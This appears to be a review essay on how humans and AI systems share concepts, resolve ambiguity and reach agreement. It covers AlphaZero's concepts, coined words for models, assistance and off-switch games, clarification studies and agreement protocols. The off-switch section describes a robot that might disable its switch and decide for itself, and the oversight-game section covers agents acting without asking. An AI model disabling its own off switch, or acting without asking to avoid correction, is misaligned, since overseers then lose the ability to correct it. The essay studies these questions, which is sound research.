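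McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero. They took positions from human games (about 100,000 games, according to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*) and calculated a value for each concept on a list, such as king safety or which side had more material. They then tested whether a simple formula could recover these values from the activity of AlphaZero's network, and for many concepts it could do so accurately. A second method, which did not start from such a list, also found several patterns that people could interpret. The Decoder also reports that AlphaZero first discovered the value of the pieces and then learned basic openings in a short burst, much as a human beginner might.

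This is good evidence that a machine can develop concepts like ours without copying them. But chess pieces and rules are the same for everyone, which probably leaves less room for different concepts than most human work does. And even if researchers can read a concept from a network, the network may not use it to make decisions.

There is also evidence that human and machine concepts differ. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a 37th move that astonished him and the commentators and turned out to be very strong. A single move could be luck or brute calculation, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for more systematic evidence in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from grandmasters'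 games, then counted the independent dimensions each set occupied, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

In one late layer of AlphaZero, its own games occupied 8,269 dimensions and the human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. The gap was slightly smaller in the layer that selects moves. These figures do not measure how much chess knowledge AlphaZero has that people lack, because a dimension is not a concept. But together with the earlier study, they suggest that AlphaZero has learned much of what people understand about chess, along with some concepts that people lack.

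### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, preferring one line of play and rejecting others. The researchers looked for what set the preferred line apart. If z⁺ is the network's activity at a given step in the preferred line, and z⁻ its activity at the same step in a rejected line, they searched for a list of numbers v such that v·z⁺ was higher than v·z⁻ at every step. They also required v to be as sparse as possible, so that it would capture one idea without irrelevant detail. Each v was a candidate concept. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

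Most candidate concepts were useless, either because they applied to a single position or because people already knew them. The researchers therefore tested whether each one could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the full version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. If the concept was real, the weaker version should have improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

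Schut and colleagues then filtered for novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining v from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

The human pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or an explanation for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play.

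In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed his bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to that same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn were still on its starting square, the same sacrifice would lose. Strong players know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but combining the two in this way was new. A grandmaster described a similar idea of AlphaZero's as "not natural".

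All four players improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. The player with the lowest score before the lesson went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while the player with the highest only went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. But their own counts of eight improvements, three ties and two declines, adding up to 11 extra puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is at most about 2.7 times its standard error. The gain is probably still real, but much less certain than the published figure suggests.

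Even a real gain might have another cause. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied something else, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, although they think players this strong do that anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

Assuming the players did learn from AlphaZero, four examples per concept seem to have been enough for some generalisation, which bears on Wentworth's doubt that learners would generalise from examples as the teacher intends. But the players missed about half of the test puzzles, and they had the advantage of a lifetime's experience with the kind of chess position AlphaZero was showing them. The researchers had also discarded any concept that another program could not learn, so the study can't show how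 much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had learned something that nobody could name. Schut and colleagues tried to describe one of the concepts in words, but conceded that they might not have captured it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for such cases. People could use some of these words to refer to a machine's concepts, and others to teach the machine exactly what they mean.

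Hewitt and colleagues argue that a successful word has a useful level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around a particular table, because people would rarely need one, while "thing" is too broad to convey much. Similarly, a complete wiring diagram of a neural network is too detailed, and a test score is too vague. New words can also protect researchers from wishful thinking. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would have given it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

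New, shorter names for concepts would be useful even if a long description in existing words can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues ask readers to imagine having to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Without the word "house", they would also lose "houseboat" and "courthouse". People and machines may already need long exchanges to reach agreement, and long descriptions would add to them.

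Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts without help. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will widen as machines overtake them. The AlphaZero results support this a little, though AlphaZero never had to communicate with anyone.

Hewitt and colleagues' method adds one new word to a language model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They write prompts that contain the new word and pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training then adjusts the new word's embedding until the model favours the preferred answers. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the user leaves the word out.

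They tried this on Gemma, a small Google model. In one test they replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". Gemma never met the requirement with the ordinary word but met it much more often with the new one. A second new word stood for variety. Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. Someone guessing at random would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

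Length and variety are human concepts that already have names, so these tests show better control of a model but no communication of alien concepts. A third test started from a machine concept instead. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word to mean whatever separated the highest-scoring answers from the lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely "good" in this new sense, but when asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word did reflect something about how Gemma scored answers. The effect was fairly small, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, when Gemma usually gave 4. People still had to read the answers to work out what the word meant.

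Work in 2026 has concentrated on teaching words to machines. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a way to train a new word on definitions instead of examples of the behaviour. The researchers used a word for hallucination to steer a model away from inventing answers. They also tested a word for recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's faulty sentence in correct form. Since the definitions have to be in human language, this method can only carry concepts from people to machines.

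*KoAGE* (2026), a test of how language models handle newly coined Korean words, suggests that redefining an old word might not work as well as coining a new one. When models had to explain how a familiar word was formed, they kept to their first analysis even when given the word's correct definition. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the structure of words more than their meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes a related precaution. Its new word contains the letters of "quarantine", and its instructions for writing training documents ban all forms of the ordinary word, presumably to keep the old meaning from carrying over to the new word.

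In the opposite direction, from machines to people, the most useful step so far is to ask the model what a new word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to make a model give incorrect answers, then asked the model what the word meant. Its answer was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model's account of its own concepts may be wrong, as its stated reasoning may be, so the researchers put each description into a prompt and checked whether it had the same effect as the word.

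Some descriptions that had the right effect made no sense to people. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms", words that look unrelated to a human reader but produce similar behaviour in a model. A description can therefore pass their test without helping anyone understand the concept. Even a description that reads well and passes might still produce different behaviour from the word on some unusual request that nobody tried. Wentworth expected this kind of failure to matter most.

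## How an agent learns what a person wants, and when it should ask

A person and an agent can agree on what every word means and still misunderstand each other, because people leave much of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks for a flight to Washington may not mention that she would pay $80 more to avoid getting up at four in the morning. The agent can ask her, which takes up her time, or it can try to work this out from her earlier bookings, which may cost her money if it guesses wrong.

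### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formulated this problem mathematically as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal. Only the person knows the goal at the start. The robot assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. If θ is a possible goal and a is an action the person takes, then by Bayes' rule P(θ | a) is proportional to P(a | θ) × P(θ). The robot therefore shifts probability toward the goals that make the person's action more likely.

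In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose the robot knows that she would make two staples if θ were below a third, two paperclips if it were above two-thirds, and one of each in between. When she makes two staples, the robot can rule out every value above a third. The remaining values average 1/6, so a staple is worth 5/6 on average. Ninety staples are then worth 75, while 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

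The person also has a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if the robot saw her make two staples, it would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If it saw her make one of each, it would make 50 more of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

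Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that the paper builds on, assumes that people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for people who act in order to teach. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen goals, robots learned more from a program that took account of what the robot would infer than from one that only pursued the goal. People who use agents probably do something similar. An editor may rewrite one paragraph more heavily than it needs in order to show the agent a style, and an agent that took this as a complaint about the content would misunderstand what the editor wants.

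The model assumes that the person knows her own goal from the start, so it does not fit the hospital manager who discovers what she cares about only when she sees a draft. The robot's list of possible goals also has to include the right one, and the calculation gets harder as the list grows. Researchers have made progress with long lists. AssistanceZero, a system by Laidlaw and colleagues, helps people in the building game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals (cited in Overman and Bayati, 2025, *The Oversight Game*).

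### Why an uncertain robot would leave its off switch alone

An agent that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a small assistance game in which a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

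Suppose an agent can buy a user a non-refundable ticket, which is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −40 if she doesn't, and the agent is 90% sure that she wants it. Buying at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average. If the agent proposes the ticket first and the user always judges correctly, she will accept it if she wants it and refuse it if she doesn't, so the average is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 4 more than buying at once.

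Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write this incentive as Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0). U is what the action is worth to the person, π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, and E is an average over the robot's beliefs. They prove that if the person always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. This holds even if the robot is 99.9% sure that the action would help, since a person who stops only harmful actions can only improve the result.

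Users sometimes give the wrong answer. If this happens in a fraction e of cases, proposing the ticket has an expected value of 9 − 13e, so the agent should leave the decision to the user if she is wrong less than about 31% of the time. An agent that is 99% sure can expect 9.5 from buying at once and 9.9 − 10.3e from proposing, so it should defer only if she is wrong less than about 4% of the time. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is quite good at choosing what to do and is taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the toddler has no idea what the car should do.

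The same trade-off appears in a formula for the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, when its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²: Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C). E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's actual worth, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or her judgement is better, and less when it expects to gain more by following its own best guess.

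A robot made as uncertain as possible about what a person wants could not choose anything useful to propose, so designers cannot solve the problem that way. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that deference will sacrifice a lot of value in complicated work.

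The result is less reassuring for agents more capable than the people they work with. σ² shrinks as an agent learns more about its user's wishes, and E[π′] shrinks as the agent's work gets harder for her to judge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. An agent that knows what she wants will do little harm by acting on it. But the agent relies on its own confidence, and if that confidence is misplaced, she will find the agent hard to correct.

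The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and decide for itself. The theorem applies to a machine that maximises the person's reward as well as it can. Developers do not build language-model agents that way, so for these agents the theorem describes an aim and doesn't predict what they will do.

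### When a question is worth its cost

In the off-switch game, the robot can consult the person without penalty. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research considered programs that have to decide whether an interruption is worthwhile. His example was LookOut, which read a user's incoming email and offered to put meetings in her calendar. It learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and estimated the probability that she would want this help with a given message. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

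Horvitz compares the options by their expected value to the user. Let p be the probability that she wants the action, b its benefit if she does, and h its harm if she doesn't, and give doing nothing a value of 0. Acting is then worth p·b − (1 − p)·h. If the program can only act or wait, it should act when p is above h/(b + h). For the ticket, with b = 10 and h = 40, this threshold is 0.8.

A question adds a third option. If it costs c and the user answers correctly, the program acts only when she wants it to, so asking is worth p·b − c. This beats waiting when p is above c/b, and it beats acting when p is below 1 − c/h. If a question costs 2, the agent should ask about the ticket whenever its probability is between 0.2 and 0.95, as these values show:

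| Probability that she wants the ticket | Wait | Ask | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −35 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −15 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

As the cost of asking rises, both ends of this range move inward. At a cost of 8 they meet at 0.8, so asking is no longer best at any probability, and the agent buys the ticket above 0.8 and does nothing below it. In general, the range disappears when c reaches b·h/(b + h).

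How sure the agent must be to act without asking depends on the harm a mistake would do, and how sure it must be to ask at all depends on the benefit of getting it right. If the user could cancel an unwanted ticket for a fee of 4, the agent should ask only when the probability that she wants the ticket is between 0.2 and 0.5, and buy it without asking when the probability is higher. Making mistakes easier to undo therefore saves a lot of questions.

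The rule depends on an accurate probability. An agent that estimates the probability at 0.97 when it is really 0.9 will buy the ticket and make 5 on average, when asking would have made 7. The rule also assumes that the user thinks before she answers. If she approves everything, as people may start to do when approval prompts come too often, the question takes up her time and prevents no mistakes.

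She may also take a while to answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that LookOut did not account for users who do not reply in time, and that the choice becomes more complicated when waiting has a cost. If the fare rises so that each hour of delay costs 3, a two-hour wait raises the cost of asking from 2 to 8, which is too much for the question to be worth asking. An agent that expects slow replies might ask, wait for a set time, and then decide for itself if she has not replied.

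LookOut also handled uncertainty by doing less. If it could not tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user pick. If the user ignored a question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler who makes occasional suggestions but notices when his employer is busy.

### When the person also has to choose

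Horvitz's program makes all the choices about asking. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, the person also has to decide when to oversee the agent. At each step the agent either acts on its own or asks, and at the same moment the person either trusts it or oversees it. She can correct or stop an action only if the agent asks while she is overseeing. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study what would make an agent ask voluntarily.

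In the main version, the agent and the person share a score with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the person does not lose. They acknowledge that this is true almost by definition when the score is shared. They also prove a weaker result for when the agent and the person each have private interests worth up to κ per step. The person can then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, that is 400κ, so even small differences in interests could matter over a long task.

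Their first experiment put an agent in a grid with three patches of lava it had not seen in training. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so she corrected the agent with a random safe move. At first, about 15% of runs ended in lava. After training, none did, and the two players had learned to ask and oversee about 28% of the time instead of 50%. An overseer who can recognise danger can therefore be useful even if she is much worse at the task than the agent.

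The second experiment used 144 office-style tasks with vague instructions, such as "Place my first trade on Binance", which leaves out what to trade and how much. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and the other as the overseer. On 30 tasks left out of training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer's decisions matched the agent's almost perfectly.

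This shows that two models can learn to coordinate their attention, but the conditions were favorable. In these tasks, whenever the agent asked a question and the overseer exercised oversight, the next step was safe. The overseer never got tired or misunderstood a question, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people for future work.

People may also lack information that the agent has. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is broken and the stack will probably fall, but the operator can't see this. For her, the retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so she expects an average gain of 49 and would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking carries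 a penalty of 100. The robot calculates that asking wouldn't change her decision, so it fetches the item without asking and the stack falls.

The robot and the operator want the same thing here, and each acts sensibly on what it knows. They could avoid the accident by agreeing beforehand that the robot will ask only when it has found a fault. Its question would then be a warning, and the operator would stop the robot. Tong calculates that this agreement would be worth an average of 96 per retrieval, after a deduction for the questions. An agent that asks about everything loses this benefit, because its user can no longer tell a warning from a routine question.

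### How people establish common ground

Tong's robot can only press a button marked "ask". An agent that uses language could tell the operator that the bracket is broken, but she has to understand the message and believe it. *Grounding in Communication* (1991), by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, describes how people make sure they understand each other. Common ground is what both partners in a conversation know, and know that the other knows, and Clark and Brennan call the process of adding to it grounding. One person says something, and the other shows that she has understood, perhaps by nodding or giving an answer that makes sense. They go on until both believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose.

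Once people have common ground, they need far fewer words to understand each other. In a 1986 experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person described an arrangement of abstract figures to a partner, who couldn't see it and had to put a matching set in the same order. People needed about 41 words per figure in the first round but only about eight by the sixth. For example, a long description of someone who seemed to be skating became "the ice skater". There is a separate mathematical theory of how many exchanges two partners need before their beliefs agree.

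When understanding fails, people repair it. A travel agent whose client wants to fly to Alexandria might ask "Virginia or Egypt?" The client may also correct herself, or notice from the quoted fare that something has gone wrong. Clark and Brennan argue that partners try to keep their joint effort low, so a speaker will often say little and rely on the listener to ask if they need more. This works well as long as the listener asks.

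Language models often don't ask for clarification when they should. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' behavior in recorded conversations. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and 16 times less likely to follow up with a further request. Early failures to establish shared understanding also predicted later breakdowns. A short, vague request is a reasonable way to begin with a human partner, but a model that answers without asking has to guess the missing details.

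Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much these guesses hurt performance in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing a piece of code into parts, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they got everything at once. When the researchers listed all the parts in a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instructions, so dividing the instructions into parts explained little of the drop.

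Most of the drop in performance came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and compared each model's good runs with its bad ones. The best results fell by only about 15%, but the gap between the best and worst more than doubled. The models tended to propose a full solution before they had all the information, then kept their early assumptions even when later messages contradicted them. Users can therefore get better results by starting a new conversation with everything in one message than by continuing to correct the old one.

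### What went wrong in conversations in 2026

Those models are now several generations old, but the problem seems to persist. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues (2026) in which current systems still gave overly long one-shot answers and left most of the work of reaching an understanding to the person.

Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology companies and heard much the same. A long exchange could look like teamwork while the person did almost all the repair, working out what had gone wrong and supplying the missing assumptions. The researchers suggest judging a collaboration by who does this work. Some of the practitioners' remedies were simple, such as giving the model smaller tasks or having it restate its assumptions before it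 continued. Sixteen interviews can't show how common the problem is, but a much larger study gives some idea.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an automated system classified the conversations and the researchers saw only the totals. They looked for friction, meaning anything that slowed or blocked a user's progress towards her goal, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. The user alone caused 19.4% of these cases, nearly always by leaving something out. The model alone caused 38.6%, mostly because it could not do what she asked. Both contributed to the remaining 42%, in which the user left something out and the model guessed wrongly.

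In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users actively tried to solve the problem. Challenging the model's reasoning led to something useful, such as a clearer request or a better result, in 81.5% of cases, and correcting a factual error did so in 76.8%. Rewording the request more often produced nothing useful. This would make sense if a correction adds to the common ground and a rewording mostly repeats what the model already had. But users who can challenge a model's reasoning probably know more about the subject, which may explain part of their success.

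Friction was often productive in difficult work such as debugging software, where a disagreement with the model may show a user why her program fails. To avoid all friction, an agent would have to stop asking questions, and it would then make more of the mistakes that Horvitz's rule is meant to prevent.

The figures are rough. Shao and colleagues adjusted their classifier's instructions on samples of ten conversations until it agreed with them completely, but that agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other quarter of a million. They had no comparable data from earlier models, so the study can't show whether friction is becoming less common. They also excluded Anthropic's agent products. In a chat, the user sees each wrong guess before the model goes on, whereas an agent may do an hour's work based on one.

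### A medical trial

Misunderstandings can keep people from benefiting from most of what a model knows. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. Doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, including one in which a young man develops a terrible headache on a night out with friends. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations, name the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and say what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

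Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to see how well they did without a person in between.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who worked without a model, chose the right action as often and named a relevant condition more often, in about 47% of cases.

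Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 of the users' opening messages left out part of the scenario. A doctor would ask about the missing symptoms, but the models often answered without asking. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

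Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, about twice as often as the participants did in their final answers. So participants failed to use a relevant suggestion more often than they failed to get one. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, but only around a third of these were relevant, and the participants had no good way to tell which to take seriously.

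The participants were not ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully. But the control group wasn't ill either, so this doesn't explain why the models failed to help. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. More medical knowledge alone would not have made much difference, since the models already identified a relevant condition in 19 out of 20 cases when they were given all the details.

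Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with patients simulated by language models. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results poorly predicted where real people would fail. A developer who had tested a medical assistant only with them would have been much too optimistic about it.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Models may guess too readily because of how developers train them. If the training rewards each reply separately, a complete answer based on a guess will usually score higher than a question, which doesn't solve anything yet. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded replies for what they led to later. For each possible reply, a second language model played the user in simulated continuations of the conversation, each several turns long. Each continuation was scored on how well the finished work met the user's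 goal plus how engaging the exchange was, minus a penalty for length, and the reply received the average score. A question therefore does well if it leads to a better document or saves the user several rounds of corrections.

The penalty for length serves the same purpose as the drawback of asking a question in Horvitz's rule. Horvitz had to estimate the drawbacks and benefits himself, whereas Wu and colleagues' model learned from the simulated conversations when a question was worth asking. In tests with simulated users on document writing, coding and mathematics, the model did 18.5% better on average than the comparison models, and other language models rated its interactivity 46.3% higher.

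The trial by Bean and colleagues is a reason to distrust results from simulated users. But Wu and colleagues also tested their model with 201 real people, who used either it or a comparison model to write short documents. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new model, and people spent 10.4% less time. This is encouraging because the model had learned from simulated users and still helped real ones. However, people can judge for themselves whether a short document says what they meant, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants could not judge a diagnosis that way. A model that learns to satisfy users who cannot judge its answers may not learn to inform them.

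## How much communication agreement takes

Even when a model's questions are the right ones, its answer may differ from its user's. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 40% chance of pneumonia, while a model trained on far more patients gives 70%. They could exchange estimates until they nearly agree, but that wouldn't help the patient if it took thousands of messages. Mathematicians have calculated how long such exchanges can take, and the length depends heavily on what the two have in common at the start.

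### Why rational partners cannot agree to disagree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason perfectly must assign the same probability to an event if two conditions hold. First, they share a prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any evidence. Second, each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence and never reveal it.

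For example, suppose a pipe burst in a holiday cottage on one of the first nine days of March, each equally likely. The insurance pays only if it burst on the 3rd or 4th. Anna checks the cottage every third evening and Ben reads the water meter every fourth evening, and each knows the other's schedule. Anna found the leak on the 3rd, so she knows the pipe burst on the 1st, 2nd or 3rd and puts the chance that the insurance will pay at one third. Ben knows from his reading on the 4th only that it burst on one of the first four days, so he puts the chance at one half.

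Anna says "one-third". Ben learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same if she had found the leak on the 6th. He answers "a half", which implies that the pipe burst in the first four days. Anna knew that already, so she repeats "one-third". But if she had found the leak on the 6th, she would have concluded from Ben's answer that the pipe burst on the 4th, and she would now be certain that the insurance would pay. Ben can therefore rule out the 4th, and he changes his estimate to one-third.

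The proof of the theorem is short. Anna would have given the same estimate on any of the days that the pair's common knowledge leaves open, so her estimate must also be the probability for that whole set of days. The same is true of Ben's. Since both are calculating the same probability from the same prior, they must get the same number.

Aumann's theorem doesn't cover how long agreement takes. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) describe later work on this question in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if there are finitely many possibilities, people who take turns announcing their estimates will agree after a finite number of rounds, but that number could depend on how many possibilities there are. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that this dependence disappears if the partners only need to agree approximately.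 They come within ε of each other, with probability 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. To agree within 0.1 with 90% probability, they need about 1,000 messages. This figure, like the other bounds below, ignores constant factors.

The amount of communication needed doesn't depend on the size of the problem, because a rational estimate moves unpredictably. If Anna could predict that her estimate was about to rise, she should have raised it already. After n random steps of size ε, an estimate has typically moved by about ε√n, so it can take only about 1/ε² such steps before it reaches 0 or 1, where there is nothing left to disagree about.

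The partners in Aaronson's protocol have to calculate exact probabilities from everything they have seen and heard, which is often impossible in practice. He also gave a method for partners who can only approximate these probabilities, but the number of calculations it needs grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε.

### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

Collina and colleagues proved a similar result for partners who reason less than perfectly. In their protocol, the model estimates the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The doctor, who may have noticed how the patient reacted to touch, replies with her own estimate. The model updates its estimate, and they take turns until their estimates are within ε of each other. They then find out whether the patient had pneumonia, and the next day they discuss another patient.

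Both partners have to meet a condition called conversation calibration. Let m be the model's estimate in a given round, h the doctor's estimate just before it, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. The model is conversation-calibrated if, for every pair of values v and v′,

Σ (m − y) = 0,

where the sum covers all the days on which the conversation reached that round with m = v and h = v′. For example, among the patients for whom the doctor said 40% and the model replied 70%, exactly 70% must have pneumonia. The doctor has to meet the same condition in her own rounds.

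Conversation calibration requires much less than perfect rationality. A perfect reasoner's estimates would be correct on average given the whole conversation, but a conversation-calibrated reasoner's estimates need only be correct on average given the last two statements. Neither partner needs a prior, and the patients can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. A perfect reasoner with a correct prior meets the condition automatically.

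Developers can also make any existing model meet it approximately. A program sorts the doctor's estimates into bands and keeps a separate record of outcomes for each band and round. If patients in the 40% band are ill more often than the model's replies predicted, the program raises the model's later replies in that band. The program doesn't change the model's opening estimate.

Calibration also ensures that each disagreement improves accuracy. Collina and colleagues measure accuracy by squared error, the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome. Suppose the doctor estimated 40% for a group of patients and the model then estimated 70%. Because the model is calibrated, 70% of these patients are ill. The doctor's estimate therefore has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.30, and the model's has 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The improvement, 0.09, is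 the square of the gap between 40% and 70%.

In general, if two successive estimates differ by more than ε, the second has a squared error at least ε² lower on average. As long as the partners still disagree on a fraction δ of days, each round therefore lowers the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. The average error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so on all but a fraction δ of days they agree within about 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is Aaronson's bound again, and at ε = δ = 0.1 it gives 1,000 rounds. Partners who start out fairly accurate have less room to improve, so if their opening estimates had an average squared error of 0.2, the same argument would give a limit of 200 rounds.

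The condition also protects against sycophancy. A model that always repeated the doctor's estimate would agree with her immediately. But if 70% of the patients she gives a 40% chance of being ill are in fact ill, the model's replies would violate the condition. Jain's proposed training objective lacks this protection.

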